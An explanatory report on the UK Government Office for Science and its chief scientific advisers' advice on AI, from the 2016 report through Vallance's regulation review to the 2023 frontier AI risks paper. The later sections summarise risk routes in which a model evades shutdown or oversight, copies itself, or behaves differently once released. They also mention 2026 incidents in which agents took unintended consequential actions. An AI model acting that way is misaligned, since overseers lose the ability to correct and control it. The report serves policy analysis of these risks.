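# The UK Government Office for Science and its Chief Scientific Advisers on frontier AI

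## What the office does and how it first approached AI

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) provides scientific evidence to the UK prime minister and cabinet. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser heads the office, which also runs long-term studies of possible futures under the name Foresight. Since 2016 it has published several papers on artificial intelligence. The later ones concern "frontier AI", a term the government adopted in 2023 for highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. As AI advances, a model that met this definition in 2023 may not meet it now.

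### The adviser and the route that advice takes

The post of chief scientific adviser dates from 1964. Its holder reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out that the role is not defined in statute, unlike the chief medical officer's. The adviser therefore cannot force departments to act and has to rely on access and persuasion. John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, described it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion".

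Mark Walport succeeded Beddington in 2013 and served until 2017. Patrick Vallance served from 2018 to 2023. Angela McLean, an Oxford mathematical biologist and previously the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, became the fourteenth adviser in April 2023 and is the first woman in the post. She still holds it in December 2026. The government's page on the post, *Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, and Falling Walls' *Angela McLean*, a speaker profile for a 2026 science conference, both list her as the adviser.

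The office advises on questions from ministers and on subjects it chooses itself. Government Office for Science's *About us* describes how it does this. For a quick answer, staff convene a roundtable of experts, pull together the evidence and note the gaps. They can call on the chief scientific advisers in individual departments, or on the Council for Science and Technology, an independent body co-chaired by McLean that advises the prime minister. In an emergency, the office assembles a separate group of scientists, SAGE, to advise the government's crisis committee. Longer studies take months. For the office's 2023 paper on the risks of frontier AI, staff consulted experts and read the literature from April to September of that year.

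Some of this work ends as a private briefing and some as a published report. When a report makes recommendations, ministers decide whether to accept them, and departments carry out the ones they accept. At a House of Commons hearing in July 2023, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), MPs asked McLean about a review of technology regulation that Vallance began and she was finishing. She told them that the government had accepted every recommendation so far and that delivery was no longer her job "because I am an adviser".

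The Government Office for Science's papers on the future are even further removed from decisions. Each page of its 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI annex A* carries the header "NOT A STATEMENT OF GOVERNMENT POLICY". This lets officials publish a description of a bad outcome without committing any minister to expect it or prepare for it. The drawback is that no minister has to answer for what such a paper contains.

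Published papers are also only part of the advice. McLean told the same Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a 40-page report arriving six months later is often the wrong thing, and that good timing matters a great deal. Soon after starting, she had attended Cabinet for an early discussion of AI, and the prime minister had come to a meeting of the Council for Science and Technology. She had spent no time with him one to one in her first three months. AI was among her five priorities. She planned to give independent advice on it, make sure the government's new taskforce on foundation models had enough expertise behind it, and challenge the taskforce's work.

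### Where the office sits, and how it differs from the AI Security Institute

From 2023 GO-Science was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though only loosely. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), McLean said she was in the department "for pay and rations" but her office was independent of it. She described her office's job as "science advice for policy" and DSIT's as "policy advice for science."

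In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham closed DSIT and shared out its work. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), sets out who received what:

- Science and innovation went to the former Department for Business and Trade, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.
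- AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI) went to the Cabinet Office.

The prime minister also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which includes No 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. It houses a new AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Patrick Vallance, McLean's predecessor, chairs the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026).

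When responsibility for science moved to the business department, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) moved with it. In early December 2026 the office named that department as the one it works with. It describes its place there as administrative and says it remains operationally independent. The adviser's office and the people who run AI policy, once in the same department, now work in different ones. On paper this changes little for an adviser who serves the whole government and reports to the prime minister.

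Other changes that summer may matter more. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that Burnham had cut the number of Cabinet committees, the groups in which ministers take binding collective decisions, from 12 to seven. The digital and technology committee was among those cut, leaving no Cabinet committee with a specific brief for science or technology. In the Commons, the committee that used to scrutinise DSIT was to become a Science and Technology Committee, with GO-Science the only body it officially scrutinises.

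AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does different work, testing models directly. According to the AI Security Institute's *About*, AI companies give it access to leading systems before release, and it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its staff study, among other things, how much a model can help with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards hold, and whether people can keep control of a system that does not fully behave as intended.

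The results are measurements. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, cited one in *Artificial intelligence update*, his September 2026 statement to Parliament: the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. GO-Science collects expert judgement and published evidence and considers what they might mean for policy, but does no such testing itself. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, for example, describes five possible courses for AI up to 2030.

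AISI also has direct access to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November, and his office published it the next day. With the AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI also in place, the chief scientific adviser is now one of several sources informing the prime minister about the technology.

### The 2016 report

None of these AI bodies existed when GO-Science first took up the subject. The office's 2016 paper *Artificial intelligence*, subtitled "opportunities and implications for the future of decision making", is a 20-page introduction that grew out of a seminar at the British Academy that February. Mark Walport chaired the seminar with Mark Sedwill, then the senior official at the Home Office, and both signed the introduction, though the views are formally Walport's. The office also drew on a closed workshop at the innovation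 charity Nesta, an evidence session for a Royal Society review, and talks with researchers at Microsoft and Cambridge. The paper's aim was to look three to five years ahead, mainly at the legal and ethical problems that machine learning might raise when used by government and in wider society.

Walport and Sedwill used "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term for a range of statistical techniques. They said it differed from ordinary automation in "setting an outcome and letting a computer program find its own way there". Most medical self-diagnosis systems of the time, by contrast, followed fixed rules, so the same answers always produced the same result. A machine-learning program improves with experience. It may learn from labelled examples, such as photographs of a particular person, or look for structure in unlabelled data, such as how many different people appear in a batch of photographs.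 Deep learning passes data through many layers of statistical operations, and nobody can explain how it reaches an answer in terms a person could follow.

This defines AI by its methods, while the 2023 term "frontier AI" identifies models by what they can do. Starting from an opaque method shaped the report, much of which is about how a decision was reached and who is accountable for it.

Government analysts were already applying machine learning to feedback on digital services and to satellite images of farmland. The Government Office for Science expected AI also to help health, social care and emergency services anticipate demand, and to help officials use more data in their decisions and reduce fraud and error. Digital records could make the process behind a decision easier to see, and AI could help departments better understand the groups they serve. It might also help to write advice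 for policy-makers, but a human would always be "in the loop" for many kinds of decision.

Walport's team saw that this person would be in an awkward position. An official who never questions the machine provides no oversight, so the decision is effectively automatic, but one who overrules it may look reckless, especially if things then go badly. The team offered no solution to this problem, and merely requiring human sign-off does not solve it.

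The main example of bias was a university that trains a program on its past admissions decisions. If earlier admissions staff were prejudiced, consciously or not, the program will repeat their prejudice. Walport's team proposed that technologists identify biases in their data and assess the effects. The team also observed that UK public bodies tended to leave race, nationality and address out of their profiling. This protects people less than it seems to, because AI can infer private facts about people from public data, as the same chapter notes, and so may reconstruct a characteristic that a program's designers removed. The team treated inference as a problem of privacy and consent but did not apply it to discrimination.

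For the sake of transparency, many experts wanted organisations to disclose their algorithms, parameters and data. The Government Office for Science noted that few people could understand the material, some of it was commercially or nationally sensitive, and people who knew the parameters could game the system. Publishing the code also would not prove that an organisation had used it in a given case, or that it behaved in practice as its programmers expected. The office proposed studying the algorithm together with its data and the people around it. In predictive policing, for example, officers' behaviour affects the arrest figures from which the program learns. The office concluded that checking outcomes and procedures might be more productive than trying to explain individual decisions.

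Accountability was harder, because there was little law on it yet. Courts often judge negligence by asking what a reasonable professional would have done, and an algorithm modelled on professional practice might pass that test by default, even where it caused harm. The team still wanted clear lines of accountability. It suggested that a chief executive or other senior figure might have to answer for an algorithm's decisions, perhaps with new kinds of liability insurance.

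Walport's team reported other people's estimates of how AI and automation would affect jobs, without choosing between them. Deloitte had found that automation would affect 35% of UK jobs over 10 to 20 years. The OECD put 10% at risk and expected the tasks within another 25% to change considerably. American experts split 48% to 52% on whether AI and robotics would destroy more jobs than they created. The team itself concluded that routine office work, including parts of some graduate jobs, was exposed as well as routine manual work. It also saw a role for government in helping people retrain.

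Firm recommendations are scarce. The Government Office for Science passed on six ideas from other authors and industry groups:

- certification for people who create algorithms
- a code of conduct
- clearer rules on liability
- an ombudsman for citizens who want to challenge a decision
- ethical review boards
- an agreed way to audit machine learning

Walport's team wrote that all of them merited further thought, but "None of these are currently suggested as government policy", which left ministers with very little to accept or reject. The team also thought it might be desirable to set up "sandbox areas" where government analysts could try new techniques safely. On ethics and governance, they deferred to a study then under way at the Royal Society and the British Academy, and they urged a public dialogue like the one that preceded UK regulation of embryo research.

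The report does not discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It also does not discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to perform at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. It does not consider criminals or hostile states using AI for attacks, and presents cybersecurity mainly as a field in which AI helps defenders notice unusual network activity. Two passages come close to later concerns. The first calls for rules that cover "autonomous software agents". The second says that people will probably need similar software to oversee machine intelligence, which raises the question of who would oversee that software. Walport's team treated this question as a possible obstacle to public acceptance.

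Much of this is excusable because the report looked only three to five years ahead from 2016, to 2021 at the latest, and the systems it described recommended films, filtered spam and sorted images. But its definition of AI already implied the problem, since a program that finds its own way to an outcome may find a way that nobody wanted. Walport's team considered only how to explain such a result and whom to hold responsible for it. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament about several incidents that summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. In each case people had set the task and left the agent alone for hours or days to decide how to carry it out.

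## Patrick Vallance on regulating AI and on its effects

Unlike Walport's 2016 paper, Patrick Vallance's 2023 advice on regulating AI was a list of firm proposals, some with deadlines. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had announced in November 2022 that he wanted advice on getting emerging technologies to market quickly and safely. In *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, a letter to Hunt in February 2023, Vallance restated the brief as finding regulation that would attract investment and help UK-based businesses grow. Most of this independent advice is about growth, which is what Hunt had asked about.

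Vallance's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* report on digital technologies came out in March 2023. Priya Lakhani, founder of the education software company Century Tech, and Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First, helped him with it. They worked with industry to find out what was keeping new products off the market.

### What Vallance thought was wrong

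More than ten regulators had digital technologies within their remit, and their mandates often overlapped and could conflict. A company launching a satellite, for instance, needed licences from the Civil Aviation Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, and possibly a third for export. Technology also developed faster than regulators could write rules, and they struggled to compete with private employers for people who understood AI. Regulators gained little from approving risky new products, so it was easier to be cautious. Vallance had also written in his February letter that regulators lacked the staff and money to run experimental schemes, but he left most of that problem for a later report.

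His remedy depended on how mature a technology was. While it was new, the UK should keep its rules flexible and be willing to differ from other countries. As products spread, regulators should experiment alongside firms. Once the technology was established, the UK should align its rules with those abroad so that its companies could sell there. Where possible, regulators should regulate the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself.

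Vallance sided with the companies on when to regulate. They told his team that regulating too early was the greater danger, and that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places in the world to build foundational AI companies. These firms stood to gain from lighter rules, and Vallance cited no independent evidence for either claim.

Vallance's report contains 11 recommendations: four numbered headline recommendations, three on drones, and one each on data protection in AI services, satellite liability, computer misuse law and the timing of regulation. Some accounts give the total as nine. Ministers reached that number in their reply by counting the three on drones as one.

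Ministers accepted all of Vallance's recommendations in the UK Government's *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance’s Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), also published that March, but accepting a recommendation sometimes committed them to very little. Vallance wanted a legal defence for cyber-security researchers who break into systems in the public interest, but ministers offered only to consider its merits and risks. He also wanted new liability limits for satellite launches by June 2023, but they aimed for early 2024.

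### The sandbox and the advice service

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product on real customers under close supervision, while the regulator relaxes certain rules and removes the risk of a fine. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already ran one for financial start-ups. An AI product may fall under several regulators, so Vallance's first recommendation was a joint sandbox, to be running within six months. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum would help convene it. The forum's members are the FCA, Ofcom, the competition authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

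Regulators would advertise the scheme at home and abroad, with clear entry criteria and deadlines. They would look for products where a breakthrough was feasible and which either addressed a social problem or built on a British strength. Chosen firms would test their products for a fixed period, with regulators giving feedback throughout. At the end, the regulators would have to decide jointly on any licences or rules, share the lessons with the rest of the market and use them to revise regulation. Vallance suggested starting with generative AI and AI-based medical devices.

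The promise of a joint decision was the most valuable part for a firm, because a successful trial is of limited use if three regulators can still disagree about it. It was also the hardest to deliver, since each regulator has its own legal duties.

Ministers said they would begin work with the regulators at once, using Vallance's design, but they did not repeat his six-month deadline. In April 2024 the forum launched the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot. A firm with a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators could submit it and receive a single informal answer for free. The hub did not relax any rules or supervise any trials. Vallance had listed advice services of this kind as something that could complement a sandbox, and had noted that the forum was already piloting one. Ministers had therefore funded an advice service but left out the sandbox, which was his main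 proposal.

Some regulators set up their own schemes. The medicines regulator opened its AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in spring 2024. The Labour government revived the idea of an economy-wide scheme in October 2025, when it asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab" that would temporarily relax particular regulations for supervised trials. Vallance was by then a minister in the department proposing it. In a Lords exchange on 16 July 2026, a minister said that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" to make the regulatory environment support growth from AI.

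### Copyright and the training of models

Developers copy enormous numbers of texts and images to train a generative model, and copyright law generally requires permission to copy. Since 2014 a UK exception has allowed text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, without permission, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed extending the exception to any purpose. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and ministers backed away from the proposal early in 2023.

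Vallance revived the idea within weeks. His second recommendation was that the government take a clear position on intellectual property and generative AI. He argued that developers should be free to mine publicly available material, including copyrighted work and databases, for any purpose. Copyright would apply as usual to the model's output, so an illustrator could still sue over a generated picture that copied one of theirs. He reasoned that restricting training data would put the UK at a disadvantage and hold back domestic development.

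In return, Vallance offered rights holders a code of practice and compulsory labels on images that AI had altered or generated. The Intellectual Property Office would also tell AI firms what the law required of them, gather intelligence on systematic infringement and encourage tools for enforcing rights. He also wanted support for watermarking and other ways of attributing work.

Many in the creative industries thought this failed to address the problem. A model trained on illustrators' work can produce images that compete with theirs without reproducing any one picture, and a rule about outputs would then give them no remedy. If AI companies could copy work for free, they would also lose their main reason to buy licences. The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee sided with the creative industries in August 2023 and urged the government not to pursue a broad copyright exception.

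Vallance had given his answer that May, at the hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Sir Patrick Vallance—Valedictory* (2023). He told MPs that people who paint or compose are influenced by what they have seen and heard, and that nobody calls this copying. He said it was difficult to decide how much influence on an AI system was equivalent, and that being able to trace its training data would eventually help. The comparison works better for a model's output than for its training, because developers make actual copies during training, on a scale no painter could match.

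Ministers had already moved away from his plan. They promised to draw up a code of practice with both industries by the summer of 2023. An AI firm that signed up to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. A firm only needs a licence if it needs permission, so the government had accepted the call for clarity but left out the exception Vallance wanted. It kept open the option of legislating if the two sides could not agree.

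In February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its AI white paper, the government announced that the working group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code. That December, Labour proposed a compromise for consultation: a copyright exception for commercial data mining from which rights holders could opt out, and rules on disclosing training data. Vallance, now science minister, defended the government's approach in the Lords the following month. Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries*, a page from a website that republishes parliamentary debates, records his argument that AI could bring growth to the creative industries too. More than 38% of creative businesses had used AI by September 2024. This did not address the objection about payment, since a film studio can use AI in its accounts department and still want to be paid for its films.

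More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest in February 2025. In the consultation's online survey, 88% of respondents wanted licences to be compulsory in all cases and 3% supported the opt-out. Peers held up a data bill over the issue until June, and the resulting Act required ministers to report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option without choosing another. Three years after Vallance asked for a clear position, ministers had backed away from two versions of a wider exception, and the 2014 law was still in place.

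### Public data, self-driving cars and the case for waiting

Vallance's third recommendation was to give industry easier access to public data and to link more of it across government. He proposed a competition in which officials would pick the most pressing problems among the 75 public services that the government already planned to improve, invite companies to solve them and quickly supply the data they needed. The data that companies found useful would then guide wider releases. He wanted safeguards, including privacy-enhancing technologies and continuing public engagement.

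In its reply, the government relied mostly on existing plans. It promised to transform 50 of the 75 services by 2025 and to build a Data Marketplace, a catalogue where officials could find data held elsewhere in the public sector. It would spend a year exploring whether to open the catalogue to companies. It did not mention the competition. Labour, which came to office in 2024, had promised a National Data Library in its manifesto, and this became the main project for opening up public data.

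Vallance also wanted clearer guidance on who is legally responsible for personal data when one company runs an AI service for another, and on when the provider may reuse that data to improve its models. Ministers agreed in principle and left the matter to the independent Information Commissioner's Office. In 2024 the regulator consulted on how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use generative AI.

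Vallance's clearest success was on self-driving vehicles. He asked for a transport bill in the parliamentary session starting that autumn, but ministers said only that they would find time when they could. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act covered only part of the intended bill but gave companies a legal way to put self-driving cars on British roads.

Vallance's most far-reaching advice was to avoid regulating emerging technologies too early. He also called for regulators to build up expertise quickly so that they could act "at the right time", but he gave no test for when that would be. Regulating AI by its uses is also harder when a single model has thousands of them. *Guardrails for growth*, a Commons report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes this point about frontier AI and argues that the most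 capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The MPs found that there were no statutory powers to gain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system, among other gaps. They too wanted AI to spread through the economy, but thought that people would not adopt technology they did not trust.

McLean completed the wider review in November 2023 with her report on cross-cutting issues, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*. Regulators had told her team that they were more likely to be blamed when an innovation went wrong than credited when it went well. She recommended that ministers state in advance how much risk they would accept in each sector, which would give regulators political cover without overriding their public safety duties.

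### Vallance's statements after leaving the post

Vallance gave his fullest public account of AI on 3 May 2023, at the same Commons hearing. He had stepped down the month before, so he was speaking as neither adviser nor minister. In the review he had referred to AI's risks mostly in general terms, often noting the downsides of excessive caution, but he was much more specific when answering MPs' questions.

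Vallance named three concerns. People might no longer be able to tell what was true, which he considered the most immediate problem. AI would have a big impact on jobs, one that "could be as big as the industrial revolution was". AI systems might also start to do things nobody expected. He thought this might be a longer-term question, and suggested that the MPs find out which assumptions led experts to disagree about it.

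The Independent's *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution* kept Vallance's "could" and his emphasis on benefits. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence detecting cancer in some U.S. hospitals* reported that he urged politicians to act immediately to prevent significant job losses, which goes further than the transcript. He wanted the government to "get ahead of" the change by working out which jobs were most exposed and how to retrain people. He spoke of a slightly longer timeframe and described a good outcome in which AI takes over routine work and doctors have more time for patients.

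Vallance was less accurate when he told the committee that the Industrial Revolution first reduced economic output and later raised it. Economic historians generally find that British output grew slowly in those decades, while real wages stagnated for much of the period. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying for workers, because an economy can grow for a long time before most of them benefit.

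When asked how he would reassure the public, Vallance first cited benefits such as better medical imaging. He opposed a unilateral pause in AI development and wanted to regulate applications rather than "the advance of the technology". But he thought countries needed a common position because none could protect itself alone. He doubted that a public project could build a language model to rival those of the big companies. He thought Britain should instead be able to probe other people's models for weaknesses, which is close to what AISI now does.

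Vallance returned to government as science minister in July 2024. Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce* dates his two ministerial posts from 5 July 2024 to 22 July 2026, with nuclear energy added to his brief in September 2025. A minister speaks for the government, so his words in this period are weaker evidence of his own views.

Vallance's 2025 remarks on AI's effects were largely about efficiency. In a Lords debate on 6 May, he agreed that a mix of digitalisation and AI could cut public spending by 4% to 7%, but added that much of this would come from ordinary digital change. On 1 September, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2025), he told peers that AI would both speed up existing work and make new things possible, and that either would disrupt how civil servants work.

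Vallance became vaguer about AI's effects on employment. In a written answer of 17 July 2025, he said the government was planning for "a range of plausible outcomes" and watching the data. He listed growth, productivity, living standards and workers' wellbeing as benefits, mentioned risks only as something to mitigate, and no longer referred to the Industrial Revolution.

Other ministers answered when peers raised superintelligence, AI that would surpass human abilities. Baroness Lloyd replied to a debate on 29 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Five days later, Lord Leong told the House that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers in the Lords share such duties, so this is not evidence that Vallance was avoiding the subject.

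UKTN (2026), a technology news site, reported that Vallance resigned as minister shortly before the announcement that his department would close. On 24 July he became chair of the prime minister's AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), he reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and to Narayan, the AI minister, who leads it and attends Cabinet. Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, was named the following month as the senior official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

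The government modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which Vallance had helped to set up. He told MPs in 2023 that he would love to see the same approach used on other problems. His new job is very different from giving independent advice, because the taskforce exists to deliver the prime minister's agenda, chiefly growth and better public services.

Vallance's statement on his appointment kept to that agenda. He called the potential to transform services, drive growth and improve lives "immense" and did not mention risk. Burnham said he wanted AI to power "a new industrial revolution". Vallance had earlier made the same comparison when discussing disruption to jobs, but Burnham used it to promise growth.

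Other parts of the structure have clearer responsibility for the dangers. In September AISI's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that countries should unite behind that principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

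## The 2023 paper on frontier AI risks and Angela McLean's advice

While Angela McLean was finishing the review of regulation that Vallance had begun, her staff were writing *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper on how AI might develop. It came out in late October 2023, days before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was Annex A to the summit's discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023).

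The science department wrote the main paper, which focuses on misuse, harm to society and loss of control. Outside experts reviewed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. GO-Science wrote the annex, which looks ahead to 2030. McLean described both documents to peers that November, at a hearing transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). She called the main paper "a sort of call to arms" and the annex "a piece of honest brokerage", because it tried to set out what people on each side believed.

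Over 50 experts contributed to the annex, "often with unreasonable deadlines", as the Government Office for Science admitted. Seven of those it thanked worked at Google DeepMind, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM. It also thanked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was by then warning publicly about AI, and academics who study technology's place in society, such as Jack Stilgoe and Shannon Vallor.

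### Why the office set AGI aside

McLean's staff started from the view that a model's danger depends more on what it can do and how people use it than on whether it matches humans across most tasks, the usual test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A model that was very good at hacking but poor at most office work would not be an AGI, yet it could do a lot of damage. They concluded that focusing on AGI "may not be productive".

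The risks from frontier AI depend as much on context as on capability. Releasing a model openly lets more people misuse it, but also lets more people find its faults. A market with a few closed models gives criminals fewer opportunities, though one undetected flaw could spread to every product built on them. The Government Office for Science built five scenarios for 2030 from uncertainties about capability, ownership, safety measures, levels of use and international relations.

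Experts disagreed about what would count as AGI and when it would arrive. The estimates they gave the Government Office for Science ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and several people at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The office did not present these views as a representative sample. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the estimated date by which human-level AI was 50% likely ranged from 2040 to 2068. Some experts thought more computing power and data would be enough to reach AGI, while others expected it to require new designs.

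The office also warned that many of those predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest. A reputation for powerful models attracts investors and users, and independent researchers generally could not look inside the models to check. This is a reason for caution, but it does not make the forecasts wrong, since the same people knew most about the models coming next. On the separate question of how dangerous AI is, McLean did not dismiss the warnings as salesmanship. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that opinion did not divide between the commercial and academic worlds.

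The annex also notes that the more general a system becomes, the harder it is to test against every possible use before release. This is a difficulty with setting AGI aside, because it means that breadth affects risk, even if breadth is a poor measure of it.

### Eight kinds of future risk

The Government Office for Science expected future risks to fall into eight categories:

- new capabilities for people who want to do harm
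- misapplication by people who mean no harm
- poor performance at the intended task, leading for instance to biased decisions
- unintended results when AI systems interact with each other
- effects on society, politics and the economy
- loss of human control, followed by harmful actions by an autonomous model
- reliance on AI that people cannot later undo
- public concern that stops people getting the benefits

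Many of these are larger versions of problems that already existed in 2023. The office therefore thought that work on existing harms would prepare the country for some future ones, and that neglecting existing harms to focus on unpredictable future risks would be inefficient.

McLean took the risk of losing AI's benefits seriously, though lists of a technology's dangers rarely include it. In July 2023 she told MPs that the summit's agenda should include public acceptability. She cited Britain's experience with genetically modified crops, saying "Let's not do that again" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2023).

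### The reasoning on existential risk

The Government Office for Science used "existential risk" to mean human extinction or the collapse of society. To pose such a risk, a model would first have to gain or be given some control over systems with very large effects, such as weapons or finance. It would then have to be able to manipulate those systems while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The harm could be indirect, for example if the model's actions led to a war. It could result from a dangerous goal, such as gathering power, or be a side effect of a harmless one.

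The office described three routes to disaster that researchers had proposed:

- **Misalignment.** A highly autonomous system that can improve itself pursues its goal in a way that harms people. This requires a system that can avoid correction or being switched off.
- **Single point of failure.** Intense competition gives one company such a lead that its model ends up controlling several key systems, or underlies the models that do. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways because they are unsafe, hard to control or misused.
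- **Overreliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on something they do not fully understand. When it fails, they cannot contain the consequences.

Experts pointed to five capabilities that would make such outcomes more likely: autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or oversight (including by copying itself elsewhere), cooperation with other capable AI systems, self-improvement and situational awareness. A model with situational awareness might detect that it was in training and behave differently after release, so its developers could miss a harmful trait.

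Experts disagreed about whether these capabilities would appear only if someone designed them or could emerge unplanned. If they can emerge unplanned, banning developers from building them will not be enough. They also did not agree on whether anyone could build a reliable off switch. The office listed possible precautions, including limits on the tools a model can use, tripwires that shut it down, and compulsory reporting of large training runs.

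*Future Risks of Frontier AI* concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. According to the executive summary, such a threat would require systems that could outpace precautions, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. These conditions are narrower than the argument in the body of the paper, where only misalignment depends on a system resisting shutdown. They leave out overreliance, in which people may be able to switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so.

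The conclusion is weak on its own because it describes the state of the evidence and is compatible with a probability of one in five or one in a billion. Researchers had no agreed way to measure the dangerous capabilities, so in 2023 no model could have passed or failed a test for them. For the same reason, the experts who thought disaster highly unlikely were relying on judgement. The office did show that people had proposed routes to disaster with identifiable steps, which is enough to justify developing tests and watching for the five capabilities. Halting development would mean giving up far more, and justifying it would require some estimate of how likely the harm is. The office gave none, and did not discuss whether developers should have to prove their models safe or critics should have to prove them dangerous.

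"Highly unlikely" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it means a 10% to 20% chance on the scale that British intelligence analysts use for such phrases, which the office printed at the end of the paper. Few governments would accept those odds of extinction or collapse. In the body of the paper, the office described the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which is not on the scale and suggests a much smaller number. The office was reporting other people's views here and may not have meant the scale to apply.

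### The reception, and how the paper has aged

Most of the published reaction was to something other than the Government Office for Science's paper. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of comments for journalists, covered both the summit papers and a speech by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, but many of the experts discussed only the speech. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, cited pages from the main summit paper. He called it a "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity, and said that his company had made substantial progress on the problem.

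Maria Liakata and Brent Mittelstadt commented on "the reports", which probably included the annex. Liakata, a professor of natural language processing who had been one of the annex's consultants, praised the reports' summary of the research and their future scenarios. She thought extinction far less likely than disruption to jobs. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, was relieved to see attention to near-term harms but called the neglect of environmental effects "a huge oversight". His criticism is fair to the annex, which gives environmental effects only a few sentences and says that energy use deserved more.

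Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made the most substantial scientific objection. He argued that models' apparently new abilities came from following examples in a prompt, combined with memory and skill with language, so there were no hidden dangerous abilities to fear. He named the main paper, but the annex's references include a study that makes the same argument. McLean's staff had treated the origin of an ability as less important than its reliability. If a model can do something reliably, it can do harm with it, however the ability arose.

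The paper's descriptions of what models could do have dated fastest. In 2023 the leading models scored above 85% on a set of mathematics problems for young children, but GPT-4 came in the bottom 20% in an American school competition. Models have since solved harder problems, as the Government Office for Science expected.

The best-known autonomous agent of 2023, AutoGPT, broke a goal into steps and often got stuck in a loop. The office thought agents would need substantial research before they could do more than basic tasks. By the summer of 2026, people were leaving agents to work alone for hours or days, as in the incidents Narayan described to Parliament.

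In those incidents the agents did things their operators had not intended. Loss of control, one of the office's eight categories, has therefore become a practical problem, though no one can tell from this how likely a catastrophe is.

### What McLean told Parliament

At the July 2023 hearing, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, that within two years AI could pose threats that would kill many people. McLean did not endorse or reject the warning. She was struck that the people who built the latest models were surprised by how capable the models were, since engineers normally know what their products will do. She called herself "a real AI optimist" and did not want safety work to come at the expense of using the technology.

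Peers on the Communications and Digital Committee asked McLean that November whether Britain had warning indicators for the gravest AI risks, as it does for pandemics. McLean, who spent her research career on infectious disease, said she could spell out how one case of swine flu might become a pandemic, but nobody had "an engineer's description" of the path from current AI to catastrophe, so there was nothing specific to watch for. The three routes to catastrophe her office had described were outlines, without measurable steps. She said it was partly AISI's job to fill in the detail, using properly designed experiments that others could reproduce, and that the field did not yet have a tradition of reproducibility.

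McLean had more immediate worries about misinformation before the coming general election. Speaking for herself, not GO-Science, she suggested a public information campaign to show people the tricks they might face.

McLean also thought AI's risks would cross borders, and in July she had passed on a suggestion for an international assessment modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The summit commissioned a report of this kind from Bengio, and McLean became the UK's member of the group advising on it.

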